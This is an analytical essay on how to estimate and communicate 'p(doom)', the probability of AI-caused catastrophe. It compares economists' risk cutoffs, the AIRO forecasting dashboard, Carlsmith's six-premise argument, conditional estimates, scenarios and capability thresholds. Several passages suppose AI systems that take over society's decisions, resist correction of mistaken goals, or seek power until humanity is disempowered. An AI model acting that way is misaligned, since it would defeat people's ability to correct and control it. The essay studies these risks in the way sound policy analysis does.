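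### A cutoff of 0.28 percent

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a much stricter answer in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They consider an AI that takes over the main decisions in society and raises growth to 30 percent a year. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, they find that people should accept the gamble only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. At that threshold, almost everyone who has given a p(doom) would have to oppose building such an AI.

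Most of the difference from Jones comes from the value of a life. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, well-being falls to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth around 430 years of consumption, compared with six for Jones. If annual consumption is $40,000, a year of life is worth about $17 million, more than American agencies use for a whole life. With Jones's value of life and their other assumptions unchanged, the cutoff would be about 16 percent. Someone with an estimate of 10 percent would then reach the opposite decision, even though nothing about AI had changed.

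Growiec and Prettner also allow for extinction that comes later. An AI may share humanity's goals at first but resist correction when those goals turn out to be mistaken. They split p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that it then takes over (p2), that its goals are wrong from the start (p3), and, if they aren't, that it can't be corrected later (p4). The total is

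p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4.

They illustrate this with invented inputs whose totals roughly match well-known estimates. Setting all four inputs to 50 percent gives a total of 19 percent, close to Yoshua Bengio's figure. Setting them to 100, 80, 10 and 10 percent gives 15 percent, within Elon Musk's range. The totals are similar, but in the first case a takeover is unlikely and ends in doom 75 percent of the time, while in the second it is likely and ends in doom 19 percent of the time. A government deciding whether to let AI take over would need to know how likely a takeover is to end in doom, and it couldn't work that out from the total.

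Under the same assumptions that gave 0.28 percent, people should even accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are nearly the same, because at a discount rate of 3 percent, all the years after the 196th have only about 0.28 percent of the total weight. Someone who thinks that people born in 200 years matter as much as people alive today should reject both results.

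If nobody can stop AI, people can still choose how much to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner calculate that removing a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5 percent of consumption every year, even with a curvature of 1. The payment could be that large because the economy would be growing at 30 percent a year, which would return people to today's standard of living in about seven years.

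They add that people should pay at least 10 percent of consumption even at Yann LeCun's very low estimate. This is misleading because that payment is what people should offer once a takeover is certain, whereas their version of LeCun's view puts the chance of a takeover at only 1 in 200.

### How far an action lowers the risk

Most decisions about AI would remove only part of the risk. Suppose inspections would lower one woman's p(doom) from 50 percent to 49, and one man's from 5 percent to 2. With eight billion people alive, she expects the inspections to save 80 million lives and he expects 240 million. If the cost is the same, he has more reason to support them, although his p(doom) is a tenth of hers. Shapira's one bit of information, whether a figure lies between 10 and 90 percent, would suggest that she has more reason.

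The example is plausible, since people often have a high p(doom) because they think alignment is very hard. Someone who thinks this may also expect inspections or extra research to achieve little. Someone with a lower estimate may think the problem is solvable and that money would help solve it.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers gave a real case in October 2026. Jacob Tsimerman had announced immediately after receiving a Fields Medal that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, and Gowers had joined the advisory panel of his new institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, because cutting a 10 percent risk by a thousandth would save only about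 800,000.

The answer is eight million whether the risk falls from 50 percent to 49.9 or from 1 percent to 0.9. Gowers didn't need a p(doom) to join the panel, and he joined partly because he didn't know how worried he should be. But he had to assume the 0.1-point reduction. Nobody has measured how much mathematicians can lower the risk, and that may be even harder to estimate than the total risk.

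The total probability also mattered to Gowers personally. He had avoided reading about the subject because he feared the obligations he would have to his one-year-old grandson if he came to believe in a 30 percent chance of extinction within five years. Giving up a career for the cause is a much larger step than supporting a useful institute, which a person can do at almost any p(doom).

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), Jones later studied how much to spend on safety. His rule is to keep spending until the last dollar takes away as much well-being as it saves by lowering the risk. The amount therefore depends on how the risk responds to spending, which he assumes removes a share of it. In his main case, spending can remove at most half the risk, and spending an entire year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of the total risk.

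Under this assumption the size of the risk matters again, because removing a given share of a large risk is worth more than removing the same share of a small one. The best amount to spend each year for a decade is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent if it is 1 percent, and 23.2 percent if it is 2 percent. If the risk is below about 0.3 percent, the best amount is zero. These sums are large because Americans value their lives highly. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Jones counts only people who are already alive.

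A p(doom) can help set a safety budget if a given amount of money removes a similar share of the risk, however large the risk is. The inspections don't meet this condition, since they remove a fiftieth of her risk and three fifths of his. A p(doom) still limits the benefit of any measure, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. At LeCun's 0.01 percent, even eliminating the risk would save no more than 800,000 expected lives.

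### Whether the number makes people passive

The critic who argued with Zvi Mowshowitz at LessOnline thinks a p(doom) also hides the speaker's own power to act. He asks readers for the probability that they will say "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute. An observer could estimate that probability, but readers can simply decide whether to say the word.

Stating a probability can also change it. If he told his wife that he saw an 8 percent chance of divorce within five years, she might doubt his commitment and put it at 14 percent, and they could talk each other into separating. He sees the same danger when company leaders say they don't expect their rivals to slow down, because the rivals can reasonably conclude that those leaders won't slow down either.

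A low figure can also do harm by discouraging the action it assumes. The critic has met people who expect AI to go well because they are sure humanity will see the danger and slow down. Sundar Pichai's optimism had a similar basis. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe is 40 percent likely if companies race and 2 percent likely if governments step in, and is 90 percent sure governments will step in. That person's p(doom) is 5.8 percent. A minister who hears "about 6 percent" may decide there is no need to step in, which would raise the risk to 40 percent. The critic wants people to state the condition along with the number.

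One reader objected that a probability can already include the speaker's own plans. He put his chance of saying "Zimbabwe" near zero, since he was alone and typing. That is a good forecast, and 5.8 percent may be one too, but a listener can't tell which plans the 5.8 percent includes.

Others replied that one person barely affects the total. One commenter thought that almost anyone's best and worst choices would differ in their effect by less than 0.01 percentage points, so it hardly mattered which choices a p(doom) assumed. This is a good defense of the number as a forecast, but it doesn't show that the choices are unimportant. Reducing the risk by 0.01 points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and even a hundredth of that would be the most important thing most people ever did.

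The critic answers that people act as members of groups. If ten million voters each decide that their support for a treaty makes no difference, the treaty fails, although together they could have passed it. Some commenters went further, arguing that people who reason alike are in effect choosing for each other. Another doubted that this happens often, because small differences in reasoning might break the link. The argument about groups doesn't depend on that claim, though. A government or the head of a large AI company can change the risk by far more than 0.01 points, and an unconditional estimate is least useful to them.

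Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that the risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat gives them less incentive to invest in preventing it. They are trying to explain why society spends so little on prevention, whereas Jones calculates that it should spend more as the risk rises. If Growiec and Prettner are right, persuading the public to raise its p(doom) could make people less willing to pay for safety.

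### A low bar

A forecaster in the same discussion suspected that the exact figure might not matter as long as it was too high to leave the problem to other people. But going from 70 to 80 percent had made the forecaster think hard about whether to do something more helpful.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He was responding to an editorial in the journal Nature that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering". In his view, Nature's editors could not possibly have had the expertise to be certain enough to dismiss those warnings.

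His main comparison is with the Space Shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. The day before the launch, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours against it. Thiokol's managers agreed with them at first. NASA officials objected, one of them asking, "When do you want me to launch – next April?", and the managers gave way.

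NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Those figures differ by a factor of 1,000, as do LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent and Evan Hubinger's of 10 percent. Price thinks AI should have to meet a much stricter standard than the shuttle because it could kill eight billion people, while a shuttle failure could kill a crew of seven. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit. LeCun's estimate is a thousand times higher than that, so by this standard he and Hubinger could agree that the danger needs serious attention without settling their disagreement.

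It is harder to say whether they should also agree to stop. Boisjoly wanted to delay one launch, which would have done little harm. Giving up advanced AI for good might deprive people of the extra century of life in Jones's model. His cutoff of 4.9 percent is almost 500,000 times Price's limit, mainly because Jones counts what people would gain from AI. Price's low limit is convincing for small precautions such as research and inspections, which make sense whether someone's estimate is 5 percent or 50. But that difference could still decide whether a permanent ban is justified, because a ban might mean giving up so much more.

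Price also considers the "Pascal's mugging" objection. An unarmed mugger demands a victim's wallet, promising an enormous reward for handing it over or threatening an enormous disaster for refusing. If tiny probabilities count whenever the stakes are high enough, the victim should always hand it over, and society should never launch anything. Price replies that people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are "very far from tiny".

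His second reply means that the threshold view still needs some numbers, since someone has to judge whether a risk is tiny, but a very rough estimate is enough. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent is about 1 in 260, and few people would call a 1 in 260 chance of dying in a plane crash tiny.

The mugger's trick also depends on being able to raise the stakes without limit. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people is less than a hundredth of an expected death, which would justify hardly any precaution. People who also count the trillions who might live in the future are more vulnerable to the trick, because a large enough future population can make almost any probability seem worth acting on.

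## Proposed replacements, from AIRO to conditional estimates

A very rough p(doom) may be enough to justify research and inspections, but critics want something better for larger decisions. A good replacement would be possible to check against events, useful for deciding what to do, and clear to a stranger. Each of the main proposals improves on p(doom) in at least one of these ways, though most take much longer to explain.

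### AIRO and smaller disasters

Three days after Evan Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard where AI models forecast disasters of different sizes. The institute had earlier run the tournament between AI experts and superforecasters. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock is part of the project, according to Harford.

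The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with only one from each model family. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the median of the four answers.

A catastrophe on AIRO is an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. A separate question covers disempowerment. The models also forecast the total harm from smaller incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. This total includes deaths, illness and economic damage, with 100,000 deaths counted as equivalent to $220 billion in damage. That values a death at $2.2 million, less than a quarter of the $10 million in Jones's model. A forecast of harm on the scale of 100,000 deaths could therefore come true through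 a cyberattack that killed nobody but did $220 billion in damage.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' estimates for 10 September. The table compares them with estimates that human forecasters gave the institute in May and June for a catastrophe of the same size caused by AI:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
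| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

About two weeks after the launch, Harford gave AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5 percent, perhaps because the weekly forecast had changed.

The definitions make AIRO easier to compare with other estimates than most p(doom) figures. An AI that killed everyone would also have killed a tenth of humanity, so the models' 6 percent for 2050 is an upper limit on their probability of extinction by then. That clearly conflicts with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent by 2036. The institute was less careful with other people's figures. In its launch post, it said Dario Amodei had given a 25 percent chance of human extinction, though he had only said that things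 might go "really, really badly".

People will be able to check AIRO's forecasts of small losses within a few years, and Harford thinks we might learn something about larger losses from them. We can use small losses to test whether a forecaster understands present-day AI, but it is much harder to estimate the risk of a huge disaster from them. Suppose AI accidents that kill 1,000 people happen once a decade. A disaster that kills a billion is six tenfold steps larger. If disasters become half as frequent with each step, one of that size would happen about every 640 years, but if they become a fifth as frequent, it would happen about every 156,000 years. We could hardly tell which rate is right from a few decades of small accidents.

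A takeover might not follow any such pattern, because an AI system that works against people is different from one that makes mistakes. The human forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* seem to treat small and large disasters as fairly separate. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. Yet superforecasters think a catastrophe less likely than the experts do, so if the small disaster happened, it would do little to show which group was right about the large one.

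Small disasters might even make a large one less likely. Some of the forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* cites a year of AI incidents as a reason for more hope that people would stop a dangerous system in time, because companies and governments had taken notice.

Precise definitions also exclude events that people care about. The panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released them.

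### Whether to believe the machines

The Forecasting Research Institute trusts AI models partly because of ForecastBench, its own test of forecasting skill. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also objected that a sports database could answer some of the questions meant to test judgment, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, while decision makers bring the company newer problems with much less data. An earlier AI model had almost exactly copied the market prices it was shown.

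Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute accepts that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age. The complaint about copying is more serious for AIRO, because models can copy good answers from prediction markets on many ordinary questions, but no market gives a reliable probability of extinction.

For extinction, the models may repeat published opinions instead. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 language models the 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for AI researchers. Longer reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.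 Kauk concludes that the models probably aren't making independent judgments and that their answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

AIRO's models do their own research and answer more precise questions, but their research can lead them to the same published estimates. OpenAI made two of the four models and Anthropic made the other two, so the median may reflect far fewer than four independent estimates. Still, the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent at launch.

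Forecasters have also been poor at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in summer 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, but it solved one within months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had. These errors matter to risk estimates because the experts on the institute's panel put the risk by 2050 five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow.

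### Splitting the estimate into steps

Another proposal is to show how a person arrived at the number. The best-known example is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
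|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that is very capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
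| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 percent and called it highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. Small changes in the probabilities of the premises can produce an increase of this size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12 percent.

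Carlsmith warned that adding premises tends to lower the product, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone split the argument into ten steps and gave each of the four extra ones 90 percent, the product would fall from 5.1 to 3.4 percent, even if the extra steps were almost sure to happen. People may also fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises came true. After a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AI, someone might find the fifth premise much more plausible than it seems today.

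The product is also only a lower limit, since catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even if there were no strong incentives to build one. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. He tried to counter the effect of adding premises by restating the argument with fewer of them, but pointed out that a short argument can make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen.

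A reader can replace any premise and recalculate. Someone who thinks recent progress has made the first two certain, but agrees with Carlsmith's original figures for the rest, would get 9.9 percent. Events can also test some of the premises. Carlsmith's fifth premise provides the link between smaller losses and total catastrophe that AIRO needs. If misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and the earlier premises also held, his original figures would give a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe. That figure wouldn't apply to a trillion dollars lost to fraud, because the fraud wouldn't resemble a takeover.

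The steps are less useful for choosing a policy than they look. Halving any one probability halves the product, so the list doesn't show whether a government should work on incentives or on alignment. To decide, the government would need to know how much each measure could change the probability of each premise, and at what cost.

### If development pauses, and if it does not

A policy-conditional estimate gives one probability of catastrophe if governments adopt a policy and another if they don't. A minister who hears "10 percent without a pause and 4 percent with one" learns how much the speaker thinks a pause would reduce the risk, which matters more than the level of the risk. Someone who doesn't know the speaker can also understand the estimate if the speaker says who would pause, for how long, and what would happen afterward.

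The institute has begun to collect such forecasts from AIRO's models, but conditional questions can mislead. Alexander gives the example of a party that wins an election because the economy is already bad. The economy may then stay bad, though the new government didn't cause it.

A pause could produce the same illusion. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out alarming or manageable. Without a pause, alarming AI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and manageable AI has a 4 percent chance. A pause would halve either risk. Governments are 80 percent likely to pause if AI is alarming and 10 percent likely if it is manageable. The probability of catastrophe is then 18 percent if governments pause and about 10.5 percent if they don't. The pause appears to raise the risk, even though it halves it, because governments mostly pause when AI is alarming.

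A minister needs to know what the pause would cause. Alexander describes a possible solution in which AI forecasters estimate many combinations of circumstances to compare worlds that differ only in the policy. The institute is studying this with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position after changing one thing. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

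A pair of conditional estimates is even harder to check than a p(doom), because only one of the two conditions can occur. If governments pause AI development, people will never see what would have happened without a pause.

Experts have made similar comparisons for nearer-term risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in late 2025. The specialists gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations and governments continued as before. With practical safety measures, only five risks stayed above 10 percent. This suggests the measures would help, but the count doesn't show how much, since a fall from 11 percent to 9 counts the same as a fall from 40 to 9.

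"Catastrophic" also meant something much smaller than it does on AIRO. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts over a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, along with the collapse of democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the damage threshold, at a cost of about $160 billion by the figure Carlsmith uses.

A minister would also want to know which measures work best. At a two-day workshop that Metaculus described, forecasters and specialists were most optimistic about export controls on AI models and limits on how outside software can use them. They especially favored limits that would stop people from using a model to start recursive self-improvement. They also noted that export controls might hamper open-source developers. A ranking like this can help a minister choose even when people disagree about the total risk.

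### Asking what changed someone's mind

The critic who argued with Zvi Mowshowitz at LessOnline would rather hear a person's evidence than their conclusion. He imagines a pessimist called Gloomer who, purely by temperament, starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime. Gloomer then learns of a promising alignment technique, and his odds fall to 9 to 1. Anyone who asks for his p(doom) hears 90 percent and comes away more worried, even though Gloomer's evidence lowered the odds of doom by a factor of 11. A listener who started at 50 percent, hadn't heard of the technique and judged it as Gloomer did should go down to about 8 percent.

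The listener can also look up the technique and test it, which nobody can do with Gloomer's 90 percent. This question would improve many conversations about real estimates too. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* raises its writer's estimate from 3.38 percent a year earlier, mostly because of a new way of allowing for doubts and other people's views. The writer's own assessment of the arguments rose only from 37.5 to 42.2 percent. The new method gives that 42.2 percent a weight of 40 percent and superforecasters' 0.88 percent a weight of 60 percent. In terms of odds, the change in that assessment accounts for a factor of about 1.2, and the change of method for a factor of about 5.

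People can also say in advance what would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tests a method in which experts write linked forecasting questions whose answers should be especially informative about AI risk. With these questions, two people who disagree about the risk by 2100 can find something to check much sooner.

The weakness of this approach is that someone eventually has to make a decision. A minister who has heard twenty good pieces of evidence still needs some idea of how likely catastrophe is, and has to avoid counting the same study twice just because two advisers read it.

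### Scenarios without probabilities

Harford doubts that even an accurate number would be enough. He repeats a story from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning about a large manufacturer of mainframe computers. Its planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but neglected to ask what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast might have been accurate, but much of the demand would be for laptops and game consoles instead of mainframes. Harford thinks the company should have thrown away its graphs and "hired a science-fiction writer".

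A government could have a correct p(doom) of 10 percent and still prepare for the wrong kind of catastrophe. It might prepare for an AI that suddenly seizes power, then lose control gradually as officials hand over one decision after another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and maps the steps from the first hazard to the harm. A government that had thought through both could look for the warning signs of each.

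People can check a scenario afterward, even if it has no percentages. Before co-writing *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo published a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checks that earlier scenario's claims and finds that most of the technical ones came true, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, followed by AI agents. Most of the predictions about politics and culture did not hold up. That is a reason for caution about catastrophe scenarios, which usually depend on how governments and companies respond.

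Scenarios are easy for outsiders to understand, but vivid details can make them seem more likely than they are. A story with twenty independent details, each 90 percent likely, has only a 12 percent chance of being entirely right. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". A government also can't use a scenario to decide how much to spend on prevention unless someone estimates how likely it is.

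### Thresholds for action

A risk threshold is a limit on the danger people will accept, whereas a p(doom) is an estimate of the danger they face. Jones's 4.9 percent is a threshold, as is the standard for nuclear reactors that Max Tegmark cited. Two people can agree on a limit of one in a million but disagree about whether a system meets it.

That disagreement again raises the problem of estimating risk, but for one system instead of the whole future of AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a framework for assessing the separate pathways by which AI systems could harm society, though someone still has to estimate how likely each pathway is.

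AI companies largely avoid this by setting thresholds for what a model can do. Under its 2025 safety framework, for example, OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and must then put safeguards in place before release. Testers can check, at least roughly, whether a model has reached the threshold, and the required response is set in advance. But a list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers that someone thought of, and a company can change its own list.

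The timing of the limit also matters, because a company that estimates the risk first can choose a limit it already meets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts setting criteria in the planning stage, before risks are identified. According to MIT's *Repository Update* (2025), a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sets thresholds in a separate stage, after identifying risks but before analyzing them. Either order would make it harder to choose a limit to suit the estimate.

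### Saying it in one breath

P(doom) spread because people could ask for it at a noisy party and print the answer in a headline. The proposals can be shortened too, but each loses something:

| Proposal | Short version | What the short version leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AIRO | "6 percent by 2050" | that it means a tenth of humanity dying, and that AI models made the estimate |
| Carlsmith's premises | "5 percent by 2070" | the premises, his warnings and his later revision |
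| Policy-conditional estimate | "10 percent without a pause, 4 percent with one" | what kind of pause |
| Exchange of evidence | "What changed your mind?" | the answer, which may take an hour |
| Scenario | a title such as *AI 2027* | how likely the story is |
| Capability threshold | "No release without safeguards if it helps novices make bioweapons" | every danger that isn't on the list |

AIRO's forecast and Carlsmith's report are hardly different from a p(doom) with a deadline once someone shortens them this way. The pair of conditional estimates loses the least when shortened, because it still fits in a headline and shows that the outcome depends on what people do. A newspaper could print only the higher number, as happened to Paul Christiano in 2023, but it would have to leave out half the sentence.
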